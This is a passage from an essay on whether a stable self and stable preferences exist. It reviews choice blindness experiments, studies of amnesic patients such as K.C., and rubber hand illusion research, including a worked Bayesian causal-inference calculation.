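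These experiments also don't show whether the hemispheres want different things. De Haan and colleagues propose a test of whether each makes its own decisions. A patient would silently choose one of four options by imagining something specific, and researchers would use a brain scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Unrelated choices would be strong evidence of two choosers. Matching choices would be harder to interpret, because two hemispheres that had lived the same life might have the same preferences and both pick chocolate, for example. It would therefore be better to ask for something arbitrary, such as a number.

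### The wrong photograph

People can confabulate without having had brain surgery. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice.

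On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter hid a second card behind each photograph, showing the other face, and used sleight of hand to give the participant the face they had rejected. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others had as long as they liked.

Johansson and colleagues excluded two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter had performed it badly. The remaining participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 percent, at the time. Including those they identified in an interview afterward, they detected no more than 26 percent. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time, but not when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. They also described the experiment as a hypothetical to participants who had noticed nothing, and 84 percent said they would have spotted such a swap.

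Johansson and colleagues recorded participants' reasons for three swapped choices and three genuine ones, and gave the transcripts to raters who didn't know which were which. The raters scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty, and the scores did not differ between swapped and genuine choices. The explanations of swapped choices were no shorter, contained no more laughter and were no more likely to be empty. The only difference was that participants questioned their own motives slightly more often after a swap, though still in just 5 percent of cases.

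Some explanations must have been confabulated. For example, a participant who had chosen a blond woman and then received the photograph of a dark-haired one might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others must have come from the original choice, as when a participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman said she had chosen her for her smile. Most were too general to classify because they mentioned features that every face has, such as a nose.

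The similarity between the two sets of explanations shows that an explanation can be confident and detailed without being true. An outsider couldn't tell from Joe's manner whether he was right about the fruit. Johansson and colleagues also raise the possibility that people usually invent their reasons, even for choices they really made, but the similarity doesn't show this. If a cashier can't tell forged banknotes from real ones, that doesn't mean most of the banknotes are forged.

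The result also fits the idea that people partly infer what they have chosen. A photograph that someone has just handed you as your choice is normally very reliable evidence, while a preference between two strangers formed in two seconds leaves a weak memory. A system that weighted each signal by its precision would rely more on the photograph than on the memory. This supports the claim that the brain builds the experienced self, or at least the part of it that is the author of recent choices. The result doesn't show whether there is an inner self, because an inner self with a poor memory would be fooled just as easily.

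### People who notice and say nothing

Johansson and colleagues relied on people to say that something was wrong. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap but don't mention it. They ran the experiment on a computer, with eight swaps in 30 trials, and measured people's pupils, which widen in surprise. Afterward they told people about the swaps and asked them which pairs had been involved.

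In the first version, 41 people guessed which of two color photographs had scored higher in a competition. They reported 56 percent of the swaps at the time. They later identified 83 percent of the swaps they hadn't reported, while wrongly picking out only about 3 percent of the other pairs. Of the ten people who had reported no swaps at the time, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along with it and given reasons for the picture in front of them, which isn't confabulation because people who confabulate are sincere.

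The second version, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, is closer to the original experiment, and its results are less clear. People later identified only 29 percent of the swaps they hadn't reported. But they failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had reported, so the memory test must have missed many swaps that people had noticed. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported them.

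Wider pupils don't prove that someone is aware of a swap, since mental effort has a similar effect. Grassi's participants also weren't holding a photograph that an experimenter had just slid across a table to them, which would have made a swap much harder to believe. Some of Johansson's participants were probably being polite, but those who praised the dark hair of a woman they had rejected may well have been sincere. *Failure to detect mismatches* can't show how many were polite and how many were sincere.

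Other studies suggest that the original choice leaves a trace even when people accept the false one. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how likable 20 faces were on a 10-point scale, then showed them some ratings that were off by three points. People missed about 41 percent of these changes. But when they were told that some ratings had been false and asked for the original ones, they gave the false rating on only 3 percent of the trials. They apparently still had access to their first impression of the face.

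### Changing people's politics

People may not care much which of two strangers' faces they prefer, so the same Swedish laboratory went on to test opinions that people might be expected to know they held. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) reversed people's answers to moral questions on a survey, and participants accepted the reversed answer as their own in about half of the cases.

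Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tested for choice blindness in political opinions shortly before the 2010 Swedish election. They approached people in public places with a survey of 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as whether to raise gasoline taxes. While a participant answered, the experimenter secretly filled in a second survey that favored the other coalition, then stuck it over the original. The 113 people who received altered answers corrected only 22 percent of those they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92 percent of the participants accepted a total that put them in the opposite coalition.

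Their voting intentions also moved, by an average of 16 points toward the other side on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in a group whose answers nobody had altered. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48 percent were open to changing sides. That total includes about 10 percent who switched coalitions and 19 percent who went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. But it also includes 12 percent who were undecided both before and after, and whom the trick hadn't moved at all. The experimenters explained the trick right away, so nobody knows whether the shifts would have lasted until election day.

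Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the experiment in Argentina before the 2015 presidential election. Face to face, 56 people accepted 60 percent of the altered answers, but none changed their vote. Online, 3,106 people completed the survey. Those with altered answers accepted 55 percent of the alterations, and then read that an algorithm had placed them closer to the other candidate. Five percent of this group changed their voting intention, hardly more than the 3.9 percent in the group with unaltered answers.

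Argentine politics was very polarized at the time, and some participants said their feelings would never let them vote for the other side. In Sweden, too, about half of those who didn't shift mentioned their ideology or past votes. Party loyalty can evidently survive even when someone has just argued against half of the party's program. One long-term study found that people's party allegiance stayed the same for almost four decades.

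The Argentine participants corrected only about a quarter of the altered answers when their original view had been weak, and far more when it had been strong. Government supporters were especially likely to correct altered answers about the distribution of wealth, and opposition supporters those about corruption. Even people who corrected neither alteration tended to be less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones.

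### Answers that last a week

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people go on believing the false answer. The researchers asked 140 people about 12 political issues on a tablet, which then moved two of the answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read these answers out, and the other half also had to explain them. Everyone answered the same questions again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week, before the researchers explained the trick. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 232 people.

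Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. When they didn't correct one, their later answers moved toward it. In the first experiment, 73 percent of these later answers were on the altered answer's side of the scale after a few minutes, and 41 percent still were after a week. In the second, the figures were 67 and 47 percent. Unaltered answers barely changed on average.

These percentages exaggerate the effect of the trick, because people were more likely to accept an altered answer if they had been unsure of the original, and their opinions on those issues might have drifted anyway. Since the tablet chose at random which answers to alter, it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, with all the unaltered ones. This comparison shows a modest but lasting effect. On a 100-point scale, the altered answers had moved about 13 points further after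 a few minutes and 5 points further after a week. In the second experiment, the differences were 12 and 7 points.

The idea that people persuade themselves by confabulating is plausible, but the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues don't establish it. The researchers emphasize that people who had to argue for the false answer shifted about 10 points more. This difference appears only among the altered answers that people failed to correct. Those who had to give reasons corrected more of the altered answers, so the ones they left may have been those they cared about least. Across all the altered answers, the two groups didn't clearly differ, and people who talked for longer about an answer they accepted didn't shift more.

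Results from other laboratories are mixed. According to Strandberg and colleagues, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found a shift in preferences between faces at first but none a week later. *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017) describes an experiment in which people later changed their answers to 70 percent of the questions on which they had missed a swap, nearly always toward the false answer. They also changed 19 percent of the unaltered answers. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) reports that false answers made voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for the moment.

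Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found the reverse effect in *The right face at the wrong place*. People confidently rejected a face they had wanted if they had reached it by what seemed to be the wrong movement, and this changed their later preferences. Vogel and colleagues suggest that people may want to be consistent with what they think they chose, or may remember it better. Studies of people who can't remember choosing help to separate these explanations.

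### Whether there was a preference to begin with

Strandberg's participants behaved to some extent as if asking had created their preferences. A week later, without being reminded, they still leaned toward the altered answers they believed they had given. However, they didn't have to give anything up for their new opinions, and no one tracked how they voted. The unaltered answers are evidence against the view that people make up all their opinions on the spot. If participants had invented their views on school reform each time, they could hardly have given such similar ratings a week apart.

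An invented reason doesn't show that the preference was invented too. Someone might like a face because it reminds her of an old friend, without realizing it, and think she likes it for the earrings. She would be wrong only about the reason. When Johansson's participants explained a swapped choice, they were also wrong about which face they had preferred, but they had pointed to the other face only seconds before. Something caused that choice, perhaps a steady taste in faces or a passing whim. Johansson could have found out which by showing the same pairs again without swaps.

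People should be least likely to notice a swap when they like both options about equally, because they have little reason to keep track of which one they get. Much of the evidence supports this. In Grassi's experiment with faces, people reported fewer swaps when the two women were about equally attractive, and in both of Grassi's experiments they reported more when they had been confident of their choice. Johansson and colleagues found that similarity made no difference, but they measured how alike two faces looked, and two women can look very different and be equally attractive.

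The experiments therefore support a limited version of the claim that people lack stable preferences. On some questions, such as which of two strangers is prettier or how to fund the schools, many people have only a slight leaning that someone else can reverse. On other questions, they resist the change. Joe would probably notice if somebody replaced his cake with fruit, but he might not notice if they gave him the other slice of cake. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate and detected about 85 percent of the swaps.

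## People who have lost their life story

The people who explained why they had chosen a swapped photograph all still remembered their own lives. Some people with brain damage don't, so studying them is a way to test narrative theories such as Dennett's. If the self is a story, and preferences belong to the self, then losing the story should disrupt the preferences.

### K.C.'s missing past and future

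Episodic memory lets people relive something that happened to them, such as the afternoon they moved into their house. Semantic memory stores facts, such as the address, which people can recall without reliving anything. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* describes this as the difference between remembering and knowing. Much of what people can say about themselves is semantic, such as where they were born, which they know without remembering their birth.

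In 1981, a 30-year-old man known as K.C. crashed his motorcycle. The injury destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus, a brain structure that episodic memory relies on, and damaged several areas around it. Afterward he couldn't recall a single experience from his life. But his intelligence was normal, and *Memory as Social Glue* reports that he still knew most of the facts he had learned before the accident, including facts about himself.

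K.C. had also lost the ability to imagine his future. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. paused for 15 seconds and said he didn't know. He described his mind as "blank" and compared the experience to being told to find a chair in an empty room. Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, later gave K.C. cue words and five minutes per word to describe an event from his past or possible future. He scored about 3.5 standard deviations below the average of 16 healthy older people for past events and 2.7 below for future ones.

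### Money now or money later

Money is worth less to most people the longer they have to wait for it, so they would accept less than $100 now instead of $100 in a year. Psychologists call this delay discounting. One might expect a man who can't picture next month to discount so steeply that he takes whatever money he can get today.

Kwan measured it in K.C., five other people with amnesia from causes such as encephalitis, cardiac arrest and stroke, and 20 healthy people. They all chose between imaginary sums on a computer. Suppose the later reward is $2,000 in a year. The person first chooses between that and $1,000 now. If they choose to wait, the immediate offer rises to $1,500, and if they take the $1,000, it drops to $500. Each change after that is half the size of the last. After six choices, the computer can estimate how much money today is worth as much to them as $2,000 in a year.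 Kwan did this for seven delays, from a week to ten years, and then for a later reward of $100.

Plotting these sums against the delay gives a curve. The area under it measures patience, from 0 for someone who gives future money no value to 1 for someone who doesn't mind waiting at all. K.C. was 0.02 standard deviations more patient than the healthy average for $100 and 0.34 more patient for $2,000. All six patients were within one standard deviation of the average for both rewards.

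When Kwan asked how they had decided, K.C. and three others said they had relied on a "gut feeling". K.C. couldn't picture himself spending the money and supposed he would "put it in the bank".

The results show that K.C. had orderly preferences, but not that they were the same ones he had before his accident. Healthy people vary a lot, so his patience could have changed considerably and still fallen within the normal range. His personality did change. He and others described him as a thrill-seeking extrovert before the accident, and afterward he was calm and reserved.

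His preferences seem to have been fairly steady after the accident. Kwan cites earlier work in which repeated testing didn't systematically change the patients' discounting. Healthy people may repeat an answer because they remember it and want to look consistent. Someone with profound amnesia can't easily do that, so consistent answers from him are better evidence of a lasting preference.

In *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues take the discounting results to suggest that people can value future rewards without imagining the future in detail. Imagining the future may still change how much they value those rewards. Healthy people become more patient if they first picture a personal event, such as an anniversary, that will happen around the time the money arrives. In Kwan's dissertation, five of the six patients responded to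 such prompts about as much as healthy people did. K.C. responded least, at about the fifth percentile. Recalling the past has a less reliable effect. In *A fragile effect*, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) found that it made healthy people more patient by one measure but not by another, and that it didn't make people more patient in a later experiment.

### The same inconsistencies as everyone else

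K.C.'s choices were also inconsistent in the way people's choices usually are. In *An Allais Paradox Without Mental Time Travel*, Craver, Cova and colleagues (2014) asked him and 12 healthy people to choose between options such as a certain $10,000 and a 90 percent chance of $15,000. In a matching choice, both probabilities were a tenth as large: a 10 percent chance of $10,000 or a 9 percent chance of $15,000.

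Economists' standard theory of choice under risk says that people multiply the value of each prize, u, by its probability. Someone who takes the certain $10,000 must therefore have

u($10,000) > 0.9 × u($15,000)

Dividing both sides by ten gives

0.1 × u($10,000) > 0.09 × u($15,000)

So the same person should also prefer the 10 percent chance of $10,000. But K.C. chose the certain gain 92 percent of the time when the probabilities were high, and the likelier gain only 50 percent of the time when they were low. For the healthy people, the figures were 83 and 42 percent.

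The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden suggested that people choose the certain gain because they foresee how much they would regret gambling and losing. K.C. could explain what regret was, but he said he had none and simply went for the money. He couldn't imagine his future, so Craver and colleagues conclude that imagined regret doesn't explain the pattern. K.C. was also about as inconsistent as other people, which suggests that his accident didn't expose a perfectly consistent preference-holder beneath his life story.

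### Where amnesia does affect preferences

Some patients with poor episodic memory do become impatient. *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, losing the ability to remember and imagine events goes along with steeper discounting. But these conditions can affect much more of the brain than the hippocampus. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* (Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues, 2021) notes that damage to that region, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, makes people discount steeply and weakens their ability to imagine the future. K.C. and the other five patients had trouble imagining the future but weren't unusually impatient, so impatience in patients with these other conditions probably has another cause, perhaps damage to the way the brain values rewards.

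Amnesia has a clearer effect on learning new preferences. In the Iowa gambling task, players draw cards from several decks and gradually come to prefer those that pay off in the long run. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, patients with hippocampal damage don't develop a preference for any deck, even when there is no delay between draws. This doesn't necessarily mean they are reckless. Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues found no sign of recklessness in someone with episodic amnesia (*No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour in a person*).

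Damage to the hippocampus may also make it harder to want things that are out of sight. Lebreton, Bertoux and colleagues (2013) found in *A Critical Role for the Hippocampus in the Valuation of Imagined Outcomes* that Alzheimer's patients were less inclined to favor options they had to imagine. With this damage, Joe might still reach for the cake on the counter but have trouble learning which of two cafeterias has the better cake.

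### Knowing one's own character

Amnesia can also leave people's knowledge of their own character intact. The psychologist Stanley Klein and his colleagues studied D.B., a 79-year-old man who couldn't remember anything he had ever done, because a cardiac arrest had cut off the oxygen to his brain. According to *Sameness and the self*, they asked D.B. twice how well a list of personality traits described him, and asked the daughter he lived with to rate him on the same traits. His two sets of answers agreed with each other and with his daughter's ratings about as well as those of healthy people his age.

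K.C. even knew about changes in his character. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* contrasts him with K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease who couldn't update her view of herself after the disease changed her personality. K.R. had trouble learning new facts as well as remembering events. The paper argues that people store summaries of their traits in semantic memory and can use them without recalling particular episodes.

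Another possible explanation, proposed in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, is that patients work out what they are like by introspection. One patient, S.G., seems to be an exception. He had lost memories of his past after his brain was short of oxygen, and Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023) found in *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* that he was less certain than others about his own traits. With so few patients, it is hard to say whether D.B. or S.G. is more typical.

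### Liking what one has forgotten choosing

In the choice-blindness experiments, some people came to prefer what they wrongly thought they had chosen, perhaps because they remembered "choosing" it. In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (2001), Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues tested whether a real choice can change people's preferences even if they forget making it. They asked 12 patients with amnesia and 12 other people of similar age to rank 15 small art prints. Everyone then chose which of two pairs they would rather hang at home. One pair contained the prints they had ranked 4th and 10th, and the other contained the 6th and 12th. After a few minutes of naming cities, they ranked the prints again.

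The patients moved the chosen prints up in their rankings and the rejected ones down, by a total of 2.33 places on average, compared with 1.98 for the comparison group. Neither group's rankings changed much for a second set of prints from which nobody had to choose. When people recognized a print from the choice, the comparison group correctly said whether they had chosen or rejected it 91 percent of the time. The patients were right 44 percent of the time, no better than guessing, even though their rankings had shifted to favor the prints they chose.

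But Chen and Risen point out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that rankings can shift like this even if nobody's preferences change. A ranking is a rough measure of what people like, and a later choice provides more information about it. Suppose 100 people with stable preferences rank print A two places above print B, and A would still be two places ahead on average if they ranked the prints again. Then 75 choose A and 25 choose B. Those who choose A probably liked it more all along than those who choose B, so they might put it three places ahead in the second ranking. For the average to remain two, those who choose B must put B one place ahead. The chosen print has then gained one place on the other among the 75 people and three places among the 25. The average gain is 1.5 places.

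Chen and Risen offer a general proof of this. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the proof is wrong as stated, though the result holds in a special case. They also note that people's rankings shift after blind choices, which their tastes can't guide.

Chen and Risen's experiments don't depend on the proof. They had 80 students rank prints twice. Half chose between their 7th and 9th prints before the second ranking, and the chosen print rose an average of 2.20 places relative to the rejected one. The other half chose after the second ranking, yet the print they would choose had already risen 1.75 places relative to the other. In another experiment with 100 students, the gains were 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it. Choosing may have had some effect there, but the difference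 was only marginally significant.

*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* applies the objection to Lieberman's patients. The rankings of Chen and Risen's students shifted before the students had any choice to remember, and the patients' rankings could have shifted for the same reason. Lieberman's second set of prints doesn't rule this out, because nobody revealed their tastes by choosing from it.

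The objection undermines the claim that choosing changed the patients' preferences. Chen and Risen argue that the rankings shift because the same underlying taste guides both the choice and the second ranking. The patients couldn't have been copying their choice, because they had forgotten it. So if the objection is right, their taste in art was stable at least from one task to the next.

Later researchers corrected for the problem by also measuring how much ratings shift when people rate everything twice before choosing, a method that *Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance* describes. Salti, El Karoui and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, linked changes in preference to memory of the choice. Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, found that past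 choices alter preferences only when people remember them, according to the Paris Brain Institute's summary, *Cognitive dissonance* (2017). This contradicts Lieberman's conclusion. If the newer result is right, K.C. could have kept his existing tastes but not adjusted them to fit choices he had forgotten.

### A life story made of facts

These cases may mean that preferences don't depend on having a life story. K.C. couldn't remember his past or imagine his future, but he was as willing to wait for money as anyone else.

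A narrative theorist can reply that K.C. still had his story and had lost only the ability to relive it. A biographer can tell someone's life story without having lived it, and K.C. knew many facts about himself. Another of Kwan's patients, D.A., could vividly describe how he proposed to his wife. But he often retold stories to the same person almost word for word, and Kwan suspects he now knows many of them as facts. Dennett's version of the theory is even safer from this objection, because other people can treat K.C. as a character whether or not he remembers anything.

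This reply shows that amnesia doesn't refute every narrative theory, but it makes the theory it defends less interesting. If K.C.'s story consists only of facts such as "I'm quiet" and "I put money in the bank", it is hardly more than a list of his traits and preferences. The patients' "gut feelings" suggest that they didn't consult a story when they chose, although people can be wrong about their own reasons, as the man who pointed to the snow shovel was.

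Patients who also lose the facts of their lives would provide a better test. When D.G., another of Kwan's patients, woke up after a cardiac arrest, he thought he was 22, half his real age, and he didn't remember his children or his home. He regained many of these facts over the following months, although he still can't recall his wedding day. Researchers could give a patient like D.G. choices about money, food and music, then repeat them once the facts had returned. If the choices stayed the same, his preferences wouldn't depend even on a factual life story. If he first chose like his 22-year-old self and later like a man of 44, the narrative theory would look much stronger. The researchers would also need to test patients with similar injuries who had never lost the facts, because other brain functions recover during those months too.

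K.R.'s case suggests a test in the opposite direction, since her view of herself stayed the same while her personality changed. Suppose a woman like her still calls herself sociable but chooses to stay home whenever her family offers to take her to a party. Her preferences would then have changed without her story changing.

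## The rubber hand and the self as a prediction

K.C. lost his memory of his past, but he presumably never doubted that his hands were his own. Yet many healthy people come to feel within seconds that a rubber hand belongs to them. This illusion provides much of the experimental support for the idea that the brain infers the self, as Bogacz's animal infers the size of its food from the light.

### Two paintbrushes

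The psychologists Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen described the rubber hand illusion in 1998. Each of their ten participants sat with one arm hidden behind a screen and looked at a life-sized rubber hand on the table. The experimenters stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand at the same time with two small paintbrushes. After ten minutes, participants reported that they seemed to feel the brush they could see, as if the rubber hand had sensed it. Eight of the ten spontaneously described the rubber hand as theirs.

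The illusion also changed where people felt their hidden hand to be. In a second experiment, participants closed their eyes and slid a finger of the free hand along the underside of the table until it seemed to line up with the hidden hand. After the stroking, their reaches had shifted an average of 23 mm toward the rubber hand. Researchers call this shift proprioceptive drift, after proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. For a comparison group, the experimenters stroked the real and rubber hands slightly out of time. This group felt the illusion for only 7 percent of the session, compared with 42 percent for the first group, and their reaches didn't shift toward the rubber hand.

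Most researchers still rely on questionnaires, which ask how strongly people agree with statements such as "I felt as if the rubber hand were my hand". Litwin, Kubik and Longo (2025), in *Novel method for rubber hand illusion strength measurement based on inverse multidimensional*, explain why the answers are hard to interpret. Experimenters can't show participants a standard amount of ownership to compare with what they feel. When equal lines look unequal, by contrast, experimenters can measure the lines and ask people to draw what they see. People also have little practice at judging degrees of ownership, because in daily life their hands simply feel like theirs.

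### One hand or two

A participant may be seeing and feeling the same hand, or seeing one hand and feeling another that is somewhere else. According to causal inference models, the brain estimates the probability of each explanation and merges the signals to the extent that they seem to come from one hand.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. Here the evidence is the gap between where the hand looks to be and where it feels to be:

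P(one | gap) = p(gap | one) × P(one) / [p(gap | one) × P(one) + p(gap | two) × P(two)]

Here p(one) is the probability of a single hand before considering the gap, and p(gap | one) is how likely such a gap would be if there were only one hand.

Suppose vision locates a hand with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and felt position locates it with a standard deviation of 3 cm. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and gives the typical size of an error.) A hand's possible positions have a standard deviation of 20 cm, and one hand and two hands are equally likely at the start.

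If there is only one hand, the gap comes entirely from errors in vision and felt position. The variances of independent errors add up, so the gap has a variance of 1² + 3² = 10. If there are two hands, they are also in different places, and each adds a variance of 20² = 400, for a total of 810. A gap of 5 cm then has a probability density of 0.036 with one hand and 0.014 with two. Since the prior probabilities are equal, they cancel out:

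P(one | 5 cm) = 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.014) ≈ 0.72

The same calculation gives 0.9 when there is no gap, 0.06 at 10 cm and only about 0.0001 at 15 cm.

Yet people experience the illusion when the hands are 15 cm apart. *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference* suggests that the stroking provides enough evidence to outweigh the distance. Two unconnected hands would rarely receive touches at the same moments, so simultaneous touches are evidence of a single hand. Before the stroking, the odds against one hand at 15 cm are about 7,400 to 1. If each simultaneous stroke doubled the odds of one hand, and the strokes counted as independent evidence, 13 strokes would make one hand the better explanation.

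The model also predicts how far the hand should seem to move. If the brain were certain there was only one hand, it would combine the seen and felt positions, weighting each by its precision. *Proprioception impacts body perception in healthy aging* gives the weight of vision as its precision divided by the sum of the two precisions. Here that is 1 / (1 + 1/9) = 0.9, so full fusion would move the felt position of the hand 4.5 cm across a 5 cm gap. But if the brain gives one hand a probability of 0.72 and averages over both explanations, the shift is 0.72 × 4.5, or about 3.2 cm. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* describes similar evidence from hearing, where people partly merge a sound with something they see when the two are a moderate distance apart, and stop merging them when the distance is large.

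Real drift is often much smaller still. In the largest experiment discussed below, the hands were 20 cm apart, so full fusion would have moved the felt hand about 18 cm. In the group given no special instructions, it moved 0.93 cm on average. To get that result by averaging, the brain would have to assign a probability of about 5 percent to there being only one hand, even though the same people tended to agree that they had felt the illusion. Perhaps feeling that a hand is one's own and feeling where it is depend on partly separate processes. *Trust me, you are there* (Frisco, Bruno and Romano, 2026) found some support for this in a virtual version of the illusion. Misleading verbal information changed where people felt their hand to be but didn't make the virtual hand feel more like theirs.

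### Testing the calculation

A better test of the model is whether people take the quality of their own senses into account. You are more likely to mistake someone else's hand for yours in a dark room, and a Bayesian model predicts exactly how your judgment should change. Chancel, Ehrsson and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership*, tested this with 15 people who were already known to feel the illusion. Robots tapped the rubber hand and the participant's hidden hand six times in 12 seconds, either together or with the taps on one hand coming 150, 300 or 500 milliseconds earlier. Augmented-reality glasses added varying amounts of white visual noise to what participants saw. After each trial, they said whether the rubber hand had felt like theirs.

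Participants reported the illusion on 94 percent of trials when the taps on the real and rubber hands were simultaneous, and on about 20 percent when the taps were half a second apart. Visual noise made the illusion more common. When the tap on the rubber hand came half a second late, participants reported the illusion on 10 percent of trials with a clear view and 29 percent with the most noise.

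In the Bayesian model, a participant says yes if the delay seems shorter than some cutoff. With poor vision, an apparent delay could easily be an error, so the cutoff should be longer. With the experiment's average values, the researchers' formula gives a cutoff of about 275 milliseconds with a clear view and 417 with the most noise. The model fitted the answers slightly better than a rival in which each person's cutoff stays the same, scoring 0.62 against 0.60 on a measure where 1 is a perfect fit.

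Participants might have been judging whether the taps were simultaneous and reporting that as ownership. *Conscious awareness, sensory integration, and evidence accumulation in bodily self-perception* tests this possibility in a related task, in which the timing of the taps affects how much a rubber hand feels like one's own. The experimenters turned the rubber hands 90 degrees so they could not plausibly belong to the participant. The timing was as easy to judge as before, but participants' performance fell to chance, which suggests they had been trying to judge ownership.

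### Feeling what one expects to feel

Participants can usually guess what they are supposed to feel when someone strokes a rubber hand in front of them. In *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand*, Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020) suspect that many people produce the feeling themselves to meet that expectation. These participants wouldn't be lying, because people can produce a feeling without knowing it. Under hypnosis, some people really feel a mosquito on their hand after a suggestion that one has landed there, with no sense of having created the feeling. The researchers call this ability phenomenological control, and people can use it without hypnosis.

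Lush and colleagues tested how strongly 353 students responded to ten such suggestions, scored each student from 0 to 5, and then gave them the rubber hand procedure. For each extra point on the test, students' agreement that they had felt the illusion was 0.57 points higher on a scale from −3 to 3, and their drift was 0.58 cm greater. More suggestible students were also more likely to agree that the rubber hand had begun to look like their own, with similar skin or freckles. Experimenters usually include this statement expecting nobody to agree with it.

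People expect a weaker illusion when the hands are stroked out of time, so this condition does not control for suggestion as experimenters have often assumed. Lush and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who had only learned about the procedure expected the usual results. The University of Sussex's *New paper points the finger at the Rubber Hand Illusion and raises* describes the illusion as "partially or entirely a suggestion effect".

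"Entirely" goes well beyond the evidence. Suggestibility accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in students' reports of the illusion and 2 percent of the variation in drift. It predicted their reports about as well when the strokes were out of time. If suggestion explains why synchronous stroking works better, the difference between the two conditions should be larger in suggestible people. Lush and colleagues had planned to test this in the students who received no special instructions. For reported feelings, their best estimate of the relationship between suggestibility and this difference was almost exactly zero, but it was too uncertain to settle the matter. For drift, they found weak evidence of a relationship. They had also told some students to expect the illusion when the strokes were out of time, but this didn't change the students' expectations as intended, so it couldn't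 show how expectations affect the illusion.

Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) argued in a letter, *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, that the same data fit an illusion driven mainly by the senses. Lush and Seth (2022) maintained in their reply that people's reports are at least partly due to phenomenological control. *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* adds that the students averaged only 1.6 out of 5 for suggestibility, so few of them were likely to hallucinate as vividly as the most hypnotizable people do.

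Newer experiments have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on what people say. *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice* reports that mice moved their pupils more toward a threatened artificial limb after synchronous stroking than after asynchronous stroking. Mice are unlikely to have guessed the hypothesis, so this is good evidence that synchronous touch affects how animals respond to a false limb. It doesn't show whether the limb felt like part of the mouse. In *Oscillatory dynamics within fronto-insular-parietal networks integrate thermosensory signals into body ownership*, people watched the reflection of their right hand where they would expect to see their left. Synchronous stimulation produced more drift than asynchronous stimulation (47 mm compared with 11 mm) and a slightly larger drop in skin temperature. But both hands cooled, and Lush and colleagues point out that hypnotic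 suggestion can change the body as well as what people report.

*Reversing the rubber hand illusion with demand characteristics and phenomenological control* proposes a more direct test, which is to suggest to people in the top 10 percent for phenomenological control that the illusion will be stronger when the strokes are out of time. If they feel it more strongly in that condition, suggestion can outweigh sensory input in such people. Ordinary participants might still respond mostly to the strokes.

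For now, it seems likely that synchronous touch has an effect of its own and that expectations inflate what people report. Either way, the illusion supports the claim that the brain builds the self people experience, since people come to feel that they own a hand they know is rubber. It has little bearing on the other two denials, because an inner self could be mistaken about which hand it owned, and nobody has suggested that the illusion changes people's preferences.

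### Signals from inside the body

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, one of Lush's co-authors, thinks that signals from inside the body matter more to the sense of self than a hand does. The heart, gut and blood constantly send signals to the brain, which has to infer their causes. In Seth's view, feelings such as hunger and fear are the brain's best explanations of these signals. Seth has developed this account with the psychologist Manos Tsakiris, who signed the letter against Lush. They can disagree about the rubber hand and still agree that the brain infers a self from bodily signals.

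Some experimental evidence suggests that signals from inside the body affect ownership. In 2013, Keisuke Suzuki, Seth and their colleagues showed people a virtual hand that changed color. The hand felt more like theirs when the changes were in time with their heartbeat. Other researchers have applied similar methods to the image of a whole body. Seth also suggests that the brains of people who feel detached from themselves may assign too little precision to these internal signals.

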